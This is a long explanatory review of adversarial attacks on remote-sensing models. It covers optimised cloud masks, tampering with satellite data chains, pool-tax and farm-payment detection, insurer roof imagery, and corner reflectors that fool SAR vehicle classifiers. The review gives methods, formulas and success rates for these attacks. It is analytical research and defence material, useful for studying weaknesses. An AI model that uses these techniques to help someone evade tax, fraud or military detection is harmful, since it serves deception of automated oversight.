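Specialised training gave no clear protection. In a separate test, where the models chose from a list of scene types, the two remote-sensing models were more vulnerable than the general ones. GPT-5-mini resisted best, but it is a small model from 2025, so its result is weak evidence of how larger or newer commercial models would perform.

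The definition of success is fairly loose. A language model scored the similarity between the descriptions of the altered picture and the target from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success. Average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.76, so some successes probably resembled the target only in part. The effect is still real, because unaltered pictures averaged at most 0.17 and never passed the threshold.

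The contrast with the 4.4% in the change-detection study has several likely causes. Fu and colleagues allowed changes eight times as large, which they call visually imperceptible but which could show as grain on smooth water. They also computed the attack on five substitute models at once. An older method they tested for comparison succeeded against InstructBLIP in 6% to 22% of cases with a single CLIP version, and in 42% with all five. LLaVA-1.5 and GeoChat also contain a CLIP encoder, so the attacker already had something close to one of their parts. Fu and colleagues did not test defences or check whether the changes survive ordinary handling such as resizing and compression.

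### Clouds made to order

Noise and coloured squares look out of place in a satellite picture, but clouds don't. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, therefore gave their changes the shape of clouds. They used Perlin noise, a standard way of drawing natural textures. The program lays a grid over the picture and puts an arrow at each crossing. Each pixel gets a value that depends on its position relative to the four nearest arrows, with a smooth transition between them. Combining five grids, from coarse to fine, gives a mask M, which sets how opaque the cloud is at each point:

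altered image = clear image × (1 − M) + cloud × M

The arrows are normally random. Ma and colleagues trained a network to produce them from a short list of numbers, so an attacker can change the cloud by changing the list. A search program generates many lists, submits the resulting pictures to the target model, and keeps and recombines the lists that most reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. The attacker therefore needs the model's probabilities for every trial picture. The search stops when the model misclassifies the picture or the queries run out.

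*FogFool*, the method in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), optimises fog masks in a similar way, and the paper describes them as physically plausible. They do look plausible, but both methods blend the mask into an image that the sensor has already recorded. To do the same in the air, an attacker would have to give a real cloud the right outline and thickness and hold it in place as the satellite passes. The smallest scenes in AID are about 300 metres across, and a light wind of 5 metres a second would carry a cloud that far in a minute. Real clouds also cast shadows, which may fall inside the scene. Someone with a smoke generator could hide a site, but that is ordinary concealment and needs no optimisation.

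The coloured square from 2018 looks far less natural but would be much easier to build. At 50 metres across, it has 10,000 tiles and covers roughly a third of a football pitch. Nobody in that study built one, and paint, dirt and shadow would alter its colours. But the materials are ordinary, and the square would stay where the attacker put it.

A natural appearance also helps a digital attacker because an analyst who opens the file sees only a hazy day. The drawback is that many users discard cloudy images. Czaja and colleagues, for instance, excluded images in which clouds obscured more than 20% of the scene.

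Some models also do badly in simulated bad weather that no attacker has optimised. Min, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RemoteShield*, added random simulated cloud and fog to images and reworded the questions as a hurried or careless user might. GeoChat's accuracy at naming scenes fell from 65% to 39%. The accuracy of their own model, trained to prefer answers that hold up under such changes, fell only from 75% to 71%. The test combined cloud and fog with rewording, so it doesn't show how much harm the weather did alone. It also doesn't show whether the training would protect a model against clouds optimised by an attacker.

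### Getting into the data chain

The main objection to all these digital attacks is that the attacker first needs access to the image file. Several parties handle a satellite image before a model processes it, and someone could alter it at any of four points.

1. On the satellite or the radio link to the ground. This requires control of the spacecraft's software, the link or a ground station. Few commercial fraudsters could manage it.
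2. During the provider's processing, which corrects colours and fits the image to a map. An intruder or a dishonest employee here could affect every customer at once.
3. In storage and delivery, including online archives, resellers and consultants who download an image and pass it on.
4. On the customer's own computers, after software has cut the scene into small tiles and resized them for the model.

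The published attacks fit the last point best because they were computed on images as the model would receive them. Fu and colleagues used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and Yu and colleagues used tiles between 256 and 512 pixels wide. Someone who alters the file earlier has to predict where it will be cut into tiles and how resizing will affect a change of two brightness levels. Yu and colleagues say their tests leave out this processing. Broad, smooth shapes such as clouds would probably survive it better than fine noise.

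Anyone who can write to the customer's tile folder has simpler options than subtly altering an image, as RAND's researchers argued about intruders in general. A landowner's accomplice could replace the new tile with last year's, hiding the clearing from both the model and human viewers. Changing the finished map would be even simpler. A subtle alteration is useful mainly where an analyst inspects the images but trusts the model's labels, or where the attacker can reach the images but not the results. Resellers have that limited access, as do people who supply the pictures for a check on their own property.

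Providers can make tampering harder by attaching a digital signature to each image. The customer's software then detects any change made after signing, even to a single pixel, but not changes made before. Legitimate processing also breaks the signature, so each company that processes the image has to check the old signature and add its own.

If a false map went undetected, the customer who acted on it would usually bear the first loss. A lender might release money for a plantation on land that its contract excludes, or a commodity buyer might accept a crop from newly cleared forest. False alarms cost less per case, typically a site visit or an analyst's time, but the costs add up when a model wrongly detects changes across a whole region.

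### Another pass or another satellite

Repeated satellite passes limit how long a single altered image can mislead a model. If an attacker alters one file to hide a clearing, the satellite returns within days and the model finds the clearing in the new, unaltered image. The attacker has gained only a delay, which is valuable mainly if a payment falls due in the meantime. A fake building added to one image will likewise be missing from the next, so an operator can wait for a second image before acting on a reported change. A land registry has time to do this, but a rescue service assessing flood damage doesn't. Extra passes from the same source don't help against an attacker with lasting access to the files, who can alter every image.

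The comparison also has to be independent of the model under attack. Feeding a trusted old image and a suspect new one into the same change-detection model isn't a safe check, because errors can spread between dates. A safer check would have a different model label each image separately and then compare the results, since the attacker would have to fool both models. Ordinary PGD changes transfer poorly between models, which helps the defender, but the 2022 attack fooled many networks at once. None of these experiments measured how often such a check would catch an altered image.

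Something on the ground, by contrast, appears in every pass and to every satellite. The best success rate that Czaja and colleagues reached was 53.1%. If each pass were an independent trial at that rate, four in a row would all show the same false label only about 8% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because some scenes were much easier to attack than others, particularly those where the square covered more pixels. Even so, an operator who compared several passes would often see the label change.

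A second satellite is a stronger check on an altered file if its images reach the customer by a separate route. If both feeds end up in the same folder, an intruder there can alter both. The second satellite's images also need to be detailed enough. A Landsat pixel is 30 metres wide, so Landsat can confirm that a large forest is still standing but not that someone has built a house. A coarse image is enough to expose a forged cloud if it was taken at nearly the same time, because it will show a clear sky. Radar satellites can image the ground whether the cloud is real or forged, though an attacker can deceive them by other means.

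## Aerial images that decide taxes, farm payments and insurance

Tax offices, farm-payment agencies and home insurers use aerial images to judge people who have money at stake and control what is photographed. A homeowner can hide an undeclared pool by covering it, without getting into the data chain as an intruder would have to do to alter a satellite image. Sometimes the people being judged also supply a picture themselves.

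Wrong results in these systems can come from ordinary error, concealment or an adversarial attack. A model that mistakes a blue roof for a pool makes an ordinary error, since nobody meant to deceive it. An owner who covers a pool with a tarpaulin hides it from human viewers as well as the model. An adversarial example targets the trained model itself. French officials have published figures on ordinary error, and a newspaper reported concealment in Greece. The official accounts of these systems record no adversarial examples, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a successful one would look the same in the results as a garden without a pool.

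### France's search for undeclared pools

French owners owe property tax on a private pool that can't be moved without demolishing it. The tax administration, the DGFiP, looks for undeclared pools with a system called Foncier innovant. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, explained in 2024 that a neural network assigns each pixel of an aerial photograph to a class such as building or water, and software turns the resulting patches into outlines. The DGFiP then compares the outlines with the land register, building permits and owners' declarations. A tax officer looks at every mismatch, and if it seems genuine, the DGFiP asks the owner to declare the pool.

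The photographs come from the national mapping institute, IGN, and anyone can view them online. According to a 2025 report by the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, IGN's aircraft photograph the whole country every three years, and each pixel shows 25 centimetres of ground.

The DGFiP's *L’intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude* (August 2022) reports that a trial in nine departments found 20,356 untaxed swimming pools, equal to 5.7% of the taxed ones. The figure was 2.6% in Alpes-Maritimes and 12.8% in Ardèche. The owners owed €4.1 million for 2022 and €5.7 million for earlier years. After extending the search to the rest of mainland France, the DGFiP had contacted more than 120,000 owners by June 2023 and expected about €40 million. The project, which also covers buildings and the land-register map, will cost €35.17 million. 24matins' *Impôts 2026, l’IA du fisc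 élargit sa chasse aux abris de jardin* (2026) reports that the search now includes verandas and garden sheds, and that those of 10 to 15 square metres are the most exposed.

The DGFiP told the Assemblée nationale that over 60% of the model's automatic detections are false alarms. Farm tarpaulins and solar panels can look like pools or roofs, and a pool that lies closer to the neighbour's house can end up on the neighbour's file. Blue roofs caused so much confusion in the overseas departments that the DGFiP delayed the search there. A union official quoted in ActuIA's *AI and tax fraud* gave a lower error rate for the test phase, three to four pools in ten. One reason to believe the DGFiP's higher figure is that it reflects badly on the agency's own system.

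The DGFiP deliberately accepted the high rate of false alarms, because a stricter setting would have missed more untaxed pools and officers can discard a false alarm before anyone receives a letter. If the 120,000 owners were those left after officers discarded 60% of the detections, the officers must have examined about 300,000 detections.

In the same trial, more than 94% of the owners whom the DGFiP contacted confirmed that their pool was taxable. An officer had already checked the pictures before the DGFiP contacted these owners, so this figure is not the model's accuracy. Neither this percentage nor the earlier one covers the pools that the model missed.

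The human check has the same gap, because officers see only what the model has flagged. They can correct a false alarm but not a missed pool, so a pool hidden from the model is also hidden from the officer, even if the officer would have recognised it at a glance. If officers also checked a random sample of gardens where the model found nothing, the DGFiP could estimate how many pools are missed, and fooling only the model would be riskier. Since 2024 the DGFiP has also been searching the departments again, a third of them at a time, for pools that the first campaign missed.

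An owner can object before any bill arrives, when the DGFiP writes to ask for a declaration. These exchanges are often needed because a photograph can't show whether a pool is movable. Once there is a bill, the owner can dispute it through the tax website's secure messaging, according to Service-Public, the government's information site. The deadline for challenging a property's assessed value is 31 December of the year after the tax falls due for collection, according to a ministry reply published by the Assemblée nationale. The tax office has six months to answer, according to The Connexion's *Is it possible to contest property tax bill from French authorities?*, although the office says it deals with most enquiries within one month.

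A false alarm takes up some of an officer's time. If the officer is also wrong, the owner gets a letter or has to dispute a bill. A missed pool means lost tax for the commune, the local authority that receives it. In the trial, the tax averaged about €204 per pool for 2022, with averages ranging from €109 in Morbihan to €252 in Bouches-du-Rhône.

### What a pool cover can hide

Hiding a pool can save an owner money even if he is eventually caught, but not enough to finance much research. The DGFiP can claim at most four earlier years of tax, and the fine for failing to declare is €150. At the average rate, an owner who escapes for nine years and is caught in the tenth pays five years' tax plus the fine, or about €1,170. An honest neighbour has paid about €2,040 by then. New pools also incur a one-off development tax, which is about €620 for a pool of 32 square metres at the ordinary maximum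 rates. Some owners aren't deliberately hiding anything. The Assemblée nationale heard of builders who assure customers that their pool won't be taxable.

The Los Angeles Times' *Greece turns eye to tax evaders* (2010) described people in the rich northern suburbs of Athens dragging tarpaulins and tree branches over their swimming pools to hide them from tax investigators. A New York Times article quoted by TaxProf Blog (2010) reported that 324 residents of those suburbs had declared a pool, while investigators studying satellite photographs counted 16,974. The covers came too late, because the investigators had already collected images of the whole country.

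Human investigators searched those images in 2010, so the episode was concealment rather than an attack on a model. Greece automated the search in 2023. OT's *Greece Targets Undeclared Swimming Pools* (2024) describes an algorithm that marks blue spots and then separates pools from basketball and tennis courts. The tax authority has since gained access to land-register data that list pools and their owners, and covering a pool with a tarpaulin does not alter those records.

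A cover should still work against a model if it is in place when the aircraft passes. The owner doesn't need to know anything about the network, but the colour matters. The Assemblée nationale's rapporteurs warn that blue and green rectangles can pass for pools, so a blue cover might give the owner away. Timing is harder, because IGN takes new pictures only every three years and an owner who doesn't know the date would have to keep the pool covered for much of the time. A single uncovered day can be enough for the pool to be photographed. The three-year interval may also shrink. In *Foncier innovant*, the deputy Christophe Barthès complained that the pictures were too infrequent to keep the land register current, and the finance ministry replied in June 2023 that satellite photographs and laser scans could later allow more frequent updates.

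An attacker could instead print an adversarial pattern on the pool cover, which is technically less far-fetched than putting a poster on a car roof. A pool of 8 by 4 metres spans 32 by 16 pixels in IGN's photographs, enough for a coarse design. The photographs are public and the DGFiP built its model from open-source components, so an attacker could train a plausible substitute model. A digital attack looks less practical, because the attacker would have to alter IGN's files or the copies that the DGFiP processes on Google's cloud.

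The printed cover would cost more than a plain one, might fail against the real model, and would save the same €204 a year. It would be worth having only if the model still flagged plain covers, and even then the officer who checks a flagged plain cover may well dismiss it as a tarpaulin.

### Farm payments checked by satellite

The European Union's common agricultural policy (CAP) pays many farmers according to how much land they farm and how they use it. In 2018 the European Commission first allowed automated checks of satellite data to replace farm visits completely, as EUbusiness' *EU looks to satellites to check farm payments* (2018) reported. The monitoring now operates throughout the EU, according to Agence Europe's *Positive report from European Commission on delivery model for 2023-2027 CAP*.

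Ireland's version covers 1.3 million parcels. Irish Farmers Journal's *Eye in the sky monitoring farming activity* explains that the system marks each parcel green, yellow or red. Green or yellow means the images support the farmer's application with some degree of confidence, and the payment may go ahead. Red indicates an error, and the farmer may receive a notice. In Italy, the monitoring applies to every area-based payment. ARC2020's *The CAP Seen from Space* describes ordinary errors there caused by irregular plots, small hedges and tree shadows. If the result is unclear, the authorities ask the farmer for evidence, such as photographs with the location stored in the file, and sometimes send an inspector.

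As with the French pools, people mainly check the doubtful cases, so a farmer whose ineligible parcel is marked green has little reason to expect an inspection visit.

EU law obliges member states to assess the quality of their monitoring, which should produce error rates for the system. The European Commission (2026) proposed restricting the assessment to the payment conditions that the system can monitor, to spare farmers and administrations work. That is reasonable as a test of the software, but a good result won't cover the conditions that a satellite can't observe, which are easier for a farmer to break undetected.

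Concealment is much harder on a farm than in a garden. Pixels in the Sentinel satellite images are at best 10 metres wide, so a one-hectare field covers about 100 pixels and a tarpaulin barely registers. Fine patterns also disappear, because a single pixel would blend 400 of Czaja and colleagues' half-metre tiles into one colour.

Each crop greens up, ripens and disappears on its own schedule, so a season of measurements matters more than a single picture. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) showed that gradient attacks designed for images also work on networks that classify time series, and that they transfer between networks of different designs. One example used light measurements of coffee beans. The researchers altered recorded numbers, but a farmer can alter them only by changing the whole field each time it is imaged. If a payment requires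 mowing a meadow by a certain date, mowing it is the most reliable way to produce the expected measurements.

A farmer who wants one parcel to turn green would need a digital attack that causes that specific error. The attacks Yu and colleagues ran on farmland images pushed the models towards any error, so they would not serve this purpose.

When a red result is wrong, the farmer has to wait for the money and prove the case. ARC2020 points out that proving it can be nearly impossible with an old phone or a poor connection. The public budget bears the loss from a wrong green result.

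### Roofs and home insurance

American home insurers use pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones to judge the condition of roofs. The Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Use of Aerial Imagery by Insurers* (2026) acknowledges that these pictures can speed up claims and offer a safe way to assess a property. Problems arise when an insurer drops a customer because of a picture.

In May 2024 the Pennsylvania Insurance Department warned insurers about their use of aerial images after investigating complaints from people who had lost, or were about to lose, their policies because of their roofs. The images did not definitively show serious wear, and many showed only discolouration or streaks, according to the department's *Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery* (2024). Buono (2025), in *Insurance Department Notice*, adds that some insurers had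 given customers neither specific reasons nor a chance to respond. Complaints have fallen since the warning, though he says it is too early to judge its effect. The Maine Bureau of Insurance's *Use of Aerial Imagery by Homeowners Insurers* also mentions two years of inquiries and hearing requests.

These cases prove that insurers made bad decisions from aerial images, but not that a model made those decisions. An employee can also misread a streaky roof, and Pennsylvania's findings are about the images and how insurers used them. Complaints can't be turned into an error rate without knowing how many roofs the insurers assessed, so there is no equivalent here to the French figure of 60%.

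State regulators have responded with different rules. Alabama only advised insurers to warn owners first and to use recent, accurate pictures, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama DOI Encourages Insurers to Use More Than Drones in Nonrenewals* (2025). In Rhode Island, a picture that is blurry or at least 15 months old can't on its own justify dropping a customer, according to AAIS's *Rhode Island Issues Bulletin Regarding Aerial Imagery* (2025). Kentucky insurers must investigate further before relying on a problem seen by satellite, but a sufficiently clear picture from a drone or an aircraft may be enough, according to AAIS's *Kentucky Issues Bulletin Regarding the Use of Satellite and Aerial Imagery* (2026).

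Michigan has the clearest route of appeal. ResourcePro's *Michigan Issues New Guidelines for Insurers’ Use of Aerial Imagery* lists advance notice, copies of the images, and an opportunity to challenge or update the insurer's information. Seeing the images matters most, because otherwise an owner can't point out that they show harmless stains or a roof that has since been replaced.

If an insurer wrongly rejects a roof, the owner loses cover or pays for unnecessary repairs. An insurer that wrongly approves a roof pays the eventual claim, and its other customers may share the cost through their premiums. Washing a roof is easy and honest, and it may improve the result if streaks count against the roof. The owner doesn't need to know whether a model or an employee will look at it.

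### When the interested party takes the picture

A digital attack is easier when the farmer or homeowner supplies the photograph, because they can alter it without breaking into a system. With a method like Fu and colleagues', they wouldn't need access to the payer's model either.

Subtle changes to the pixels are useful only if a model makes the decision. An employee who opens the picture will still see a damaged roof or an unmown field. The sender also gets few attempts, since a farmer who submits hundreds of photographs of one field to see which ones pass will attract attention. An upload page that immediately accepted or rejected each picture would be easier to attack, because the sender could keep adjusting the file until it passed.

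Simpler deceptions work on people as well as on models. A farmer can photograph a neighbour's field or send last year's picture, and a claimant can use an image generator to add storm damage to an undamaged roof. The location and time stored in an image file are meant to prevent the first two, but ordinary software can change them. An agency or insurer gets better protection from its own camera app, which can digitally sign a picture as soon as the user takes it, although the user can still photograph a print.

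Storm claims are probably the weakest point for insurers. Vermont's August 2026 rules require an on-site inspection when aerial images are inconclusive, according to AAIS's *Vermont Issues Bulletin Regarding Aerial Imagery* (2026). But the Vermont Department of Financial Regulation's *Use of Aerial Imagery by Property & Casualty Insurers* (2026) waives the requirement for claims after extreme weather if inspectors can't easily reach the property. The exception is sensible because people with damaged homes need money quickly. It also means that insurers may have to rely on images just when claims are most numerous, and some of those images may come from the claimants. A dated aerial photograph from before the storm would at least let the insurer check that the claimant's picture shows the right house and that the damage is new.

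## Satellite radar and metal reflectors

Clouds often hide the ground just after a storm, when insurers and rescue services most want pictures of it. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works through cloud and in the dark because a satellite or aircraft sends out its own radio pulses and combines the echoes into an image. In June 2025, ICEYE operated 48 radar satellites and Capella Space operated seven, according to *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025). Trained models pick out vehicles and ships in SAR images, but in simulations a few pieces of metal on the ground can cause these models to make mistakes.

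### How a moving radar forms an image

A radar measures distance by timing how long an echo takes to return. Each pulse is a chirp, a burst of radio waves whose frequency rises steadily, and software compresses its echo into a short spike. A wider range of frequencies gives a shorter spike. The smallest difference in distance that the radar can resolve is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the width of the frequency range. This is 25 centimetres for the radar that Lemeire and colleagues simulated, which had a B of 591 MHz.

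SAR uses its own movement to separate objects that are equally far away but at different points along the flight path. Timing can't separate them because their echoes arrive together, and a stationary radar would need an antenna hundreds of metres long to do it from several kilometres away. As the radar flies past, its distance to each point on the ground changes slightly from pulse to pulse. This changes the phase of the echo, meaning where the returning wave is in its cycle. Each point produces its own sequence of phases, so software can search the recording for each sequence and add up the echoes that match it.

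The smallest detail a radar can resolve along its flight path is λR/2L, where λ is the wavelength, R the distance to the scene and L the length of path over which the radar collects echoes. The simulated radar has a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres and is 4.5 kilometres from the scene. To resolve 30 centimetres, it has to collect echoes along about 230 metres of its path. Flying at 50 metres a second, it covers that distance in just under five seconds and sends roughly 5,600 pulses.

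The image shows how strongly each point sends the pulses back. Calm water reflects them away from the radar and looks black, while rough ground returns a little and looks grey. Vehicles and buildings often look bright because they have smooth surfaces that meet at right angles and reflect the pulses back. A tall object casts a radar shadow, a dark area behind it that the pulses don't reach.

### Why a corner reflector looks so bright

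A corner reflector consists of three metal plates that meet at right angles, like the floor and two walls in the corner of a room. Each plate reverses one component of a wave's direction, so a wave that arrives in direction (u, v, w) and bounces once off each plate leaves in direction (−u, −v, −w), straight back to the radar. All these three-bounce paths are the same length as a trip to the innermost point of the corner and back. The echoes therefore return in step and add up, and the image shows one bright spot at that point.

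Engineers express the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section, σ. This is the area that would intercept enough power to produce the same echo if the object scattered that power equally in all directions. For a flat plate of area A that faces the radar directly, σ = 4πA²/λ². The area counts twice because a larger plate intercepts more power and also sends it back in a narrower beam. A corner reflector with square plates of edge a, seen from its best angle, has an outline of area √3·a². It acts like a flat plate of that size, which gives its peak cross-section:

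σ = 12πa⁴/λ²

At 12 GHz, where the wavelength is 2.5 centimetres, a reflector made of square plates with an edge of 0.305 metres (one foot) has a radar cross-section of about 520 square metres, although its outline covers only 0.16 square metres. Zhang and colleagues at RAND likewise give 500 square metres for a reflector one foot wide. Doubling the edge multiplies the cross-section by 16, to more than 8,000 square metres. Triangular plates with the same edge as the square ones would give a ninth of the cross-section.

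A metal reflector can be about the size of a single pixel and still dominate that part of the radar image because, unlike a printed patch, it has no pattern that the sensor must resolve. It needs no power or electronics, and RAND calls it cheap and portable. These traits make it attractive to an attacker, but it returns a strong echo over only about a quarter of the horizon, so covering every direction takes at least four.

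### From pixel noise to pieces of metal

Research on attacking SAR models began around 2020 with methods developed for photographs. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, list tests of the one-step gradient attack and several related methods, all of which changed pixels in the finished image. These attacks fooled the models easily, but random noise or routine filtering could remove such small changes. It was also unclear what anyone could place on the ground to produce them, because a real object's echo spreads into neighbouring pixels in a characteristic pattern of faint side spots.

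Peng and colleagues therefore let the attacker add only echoes that simple shapes could produce. They used an established model that describes each added object, or scatterer, by seven numbers: its strength, two coordinates, length, orientation, and how its echo varies with frequency and with viewing angle. For a corner reflector, leaving out a small correction for the viewing angle, the echo is:

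E(f, φ) = A · (jf/f_c) · exp[−j(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)]

Here f is the frequency, f_c the middle of the radar's frequency range and φ the direction from which the radar looks. A is the strength of the echo, x and y give the reflector's position, and j is the square root of −1. The exponential represents the phase, which depends on the distance the wave travels to the reflector and back. The program calculates E for many frequencies and directions, and a Fourier transform turns the results into a bright spot at the reflector's position. The program then adds this spot to the original image, measures the classifier's error, and adjusts the seven numbers to increase that error.

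The test images came from MSTAR, a collection that two US military research agencies made in the 1990s. Each image shows one of ten types of military vehicle, roughly in the centre. Adding one scatterer caused eight networks to misclassify the vehicle in 53.7% of cases on average. Two scatterers raised the rate to 77.1%, and three to 87.2%. In one example, a classifier identified a rocket launcher as a tank with 97.43% confidence. Noise and filtering weakened the scatterer attacks less than the pixel attacks.

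These were still edited images, and some of the scatterers couldn't have existed. The program liked to put them in the vehicle's radar shadow, which contains much of the information about its shape. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, point out that a real reflector there would hardly show, because few pulses reach it. The shadow also moves when the radar looks from another side. They therefore required every scatterer to sit on the vehicle, where it would also travel along if the vehicle moved. Their program maximises:

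L(F(x′), y) + (λ/N) · Σ S(xᵢ, yᵢ)

The first term is the classifier's loss on the altered image x′. In the second, N is the number of scatterers, λ is now a weight, not a wavelength, and S is a score for each scatterer's position. The score is at its maximum everywhere on the vehicle and falls steeply outside it, so scatterers can move freely over the vehicle but are pulled back if they leave it.

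With one to three scatterers, this attack did significantly better than the 2022 method against nine classifiers. But the comparison favours the new attack, because Ye and colleagues deleted every scatterer that wasn't on the vehicle before counting successes, and the older method wasn't designed to keep its scatterers there. Their result is better evidence that the earlier success rates depended on placing scatterers in impossible positions than that the new attack is strong. The new attack also assumes a stationary vehicle and a known viewing direction.

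*SRAW-Attack* (2026) describes a purely digital attack that slightly warps an image to disturb the background cues that SAR classifiers use. In MSTAR, all the images of one vehicle type at a given camera height show the same vehicle in the same place, so a classifier can partly learn to recognise the field where the vehicle stood. Classifiers commonly score above 99% on MSTAR, but one that depends on such cues may be easier to fool than one trained on vehicles in many places.

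### Four reflectors and an unknown viewing angle

Someone who wants to disguise a vehicle usually doesn't know from which side the next satellite will look. *SAIPAS*, first posted in November 2025, was designed for that situation. The attacker knows the classifier and the radar's technical specifications but not the viewing angle. Lemeire and colleagues looked for one arrangement of reflectors that would work on average from all sides:

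max over Θ of the average over n of L(f(Iₙ + Rₙ(Θ)), y)

Θ contains the reflectors' positions and orientations, and f is the classifier. Iₙ is the vehicle's image from viewing angle n, and Rₙ is the image of the reflectors from the same angle. Adding the two images is reasonable because SAR processing is linear, so the echoes from two objects add up in the image much as they do at the antenna.

To get Rₙ, the program simulates the radar from the pulse onwards. It calculates 15 ways for a wave to bounce inside each reflector: three with one bounce, six with two and six with three. It then passes the combined echo through the same processing steps as a real radar. The standard set-up has four reflectors with 30-centimetre edges, facing four directions 90 degrees apart, so that at least one is always visible. That leaves 13 numbers to choose. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the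 best of many trial arrangements, found better solutions than the three other search methods tested.

The main target was AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR. The fooling rate is the share of images that the network labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards, averaged over the ten vehicle types.

| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the viewing angle | Placement | Fooling rate |
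|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nothing | Random | 7.4% |
| 3 | Nothing | Optimised | 40.7% |
| 4 | Nothing | Optimised | 69.1% |
| 8 | Nothing | Optimised | 82.2% |
| 1 | Correct to within 45 degrees | Optimised | 47.3% |
| 1 | Exact | Optimised | Up to 99.2% |

The last row shows how much earlier studies gained by assuming a known angle. When the angle was known, a single reflector was almost always enough, although the team tested it only on the image they had computed it for. Satellite orbits are predictable, so an attacker could realistically narrow down the angle if they knew which satellite to expect, but not if they were worried about every radar satellite.

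Lemeire and colleagues take the gap between 7.4% and 69.1% as confirmation that the attack exploits weaknesses in the network, and that the effect of adding bright spots doesn't explain its success alone. The random control is a little too weak to prove this, because it drew positions at random from the scene and some reflectors probably landed well away from the vehicle. In the one optimised arrangement that the paper lists in full, all four reflectors are within 3.6 metres of the centre. Random positions on the vehicle would have been a fairer comparison.

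The attack also worked on some networks it wasn't computed for. Reflectors optimised against AConvNet fooled AlexNet, an older network designed for photographs, in 76.9% of cases. Reflectors optimised against most other networks transferred less well, and all the networks were trained on the same MSTAR images.

### What a field test would have to show

*SAIPAS* states that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR system. The statement is recent, since the paper's current version cites a web page accessed on 6 October 2026. "Physical" in this literature therefore means that the attack could in principle be built. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, use "physically realizable" in this sense for a patch that weakens echoes, which they connect with electronic jamming.

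Real reflectors almost certainly produce bright spots, since engineers routinely put them in fields to calibrate radar satellites. The reflection model in *SAIPAS* also builds on a 1995 method that agreed closely with measurements. It is still unclear whether spots of the right brightness would appear in the right places on a real vehicle.

Brightness is the weakest part of the simulation, because MSTAR stores its images on an arbitrary scale and nobody can calculate from them how bright a reflector should look beside a tank. Lemeire and colleagues assumed that a 30-centimetre reflector facing the radar would be half as bright as the brightest point on a typical vehicle. Their tests suggest that brightness affects the attack's success. When they fixed the reflectors' orientations instead of optimising them, which removed most of their control over brightness, the fooling rate fell from 69.1%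 to 59.8%. A reflector's radar cross-section grows with the fourth power of its edge length, so one built 10% too large would return an echo 46% stronger than planned.

The simulation also leaves out waves that bounce between the reflector and the vehicle, and cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. The second omission probably makes the attack seem more effective than it is, since a turret could easily hide a reflector from one side. The computed positions may also be unusable if, for example, they cover a hatch or a sensor. And if the vehicle moves relative to its background, somebody may have to realign the reflectors.

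### An attacker with only simulated images

Most of these attackers have another unrealistic advantage, because they know the classifier or its training images. Military users keep both secret, and commercial providers may too. But the owner of a vehicle or ship knows its shape and can calculate how it would look to radar. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested how well an attack based on that knowledge works. ("ATR" stands for automatic target recognition.) They used a public collection that pairs real radar images of vehicles with computer-generated ones. They trained a substitute model and computed the attack on the generated images alone, then applied it to real images and to classifiers trained on real images.

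The attack was much weaker with generated images. For one substitute network, ordinary pixel changes fooled eleven classifiers in 51.9% of cases on average when the attacker had real data, and in 25.0% with only generated data. The team then improved the substitute without any real images. They made a noisy copy of the generated images to stand in for the unknown real ones, and adjusted the substitute until its gradients pointed in similar directions on both sets. This raised the success rate to 47.4%, close to the rate with real data.

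An attacker without access to the target can't judge a substitute's attacks by how well it recognises real vehicles. Training on noisy images raised one substitute's accuracy on real images from 66% to 91% but lowered its attacks' success rate from 25.0% to 17.6%. The version with the most successful attacks recognised only 47% of real images.

The team also tried the 2022 scatterer attack in this setting. Three scatterers computed from generated images fooled four classifiers in 26.25% of cases on average, and in 35.25% with the improved substitute. The test used only 100 images, ten for each type of vehicle. The original attack reached 87.2% with three scatterers, though on different images and networks. A success rate of roughly a quarter to a third is more realistic for an outsider, and even that assumes a matching view of the vehicle and perfectly placed scatterers. That may be too unreliable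 for a smuggler with one valuable cargo.

### RAND's case against reflectors

In RAND's study of military AI, finished before most of this work appeared, Zhang and colleagues reached a sceptical conclusion with a simpler method. They trained a detector to find and classify MSTAR vehicles that had already been pasted into larger radar scenes. They then added a simulated one-foot reflector to the centre of each vehicle, without optimising anything against the detector.

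They measured the result by mean average precision, which the drone studies also used. For each vehicle type, the evaluation program ranks the detector's boxes from most to least confident. A box is right only if it fits the vehicle and has the correct label. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of all vehicles of that type that the detector has found. Average precision summarises how high precision stays as recall increases, and the mean is taken over the ten types. Because the score combines precision and recall, a score of 57% doesn't mean that the detector found 57% of the vehicles.

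| Simulated test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| The same, after retraining the detector | 56% |

The fall from 57% to 32% shows that an attacker can substantially lower a detector's score without knowing anything about the detector. It also supports the doubt about the random control in *SAIPAS*, since some of a reflector's effect evidently comes just from being on the vehicle. But the score combines missed vehicles with mislabelled ones, so it's unclear how many vehicles the reflectors hid, and they may mostly have made the detector name the wrong type.

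RAND's main argument, based on the recovery to 56%, is that retraining makes the trick useless once the operator has seen it. Peng and colleagues found something similar in 2022. Training AConvNet on their scatterers improved its accuracy under attack by more than 40% on average, while training it on ordinary pixel attacks hardly helped.

Retraining is a weaker defense than RAND's figures suggest. The detector learned to cope with one reflector in one known position. RAND didn't report what happens if the attacker then moves the reflector or computes a new arrangement against the retrained detector, as a serious opponent would. Later retraining may also not matter to an attacker who needs to deceive the detector only once.

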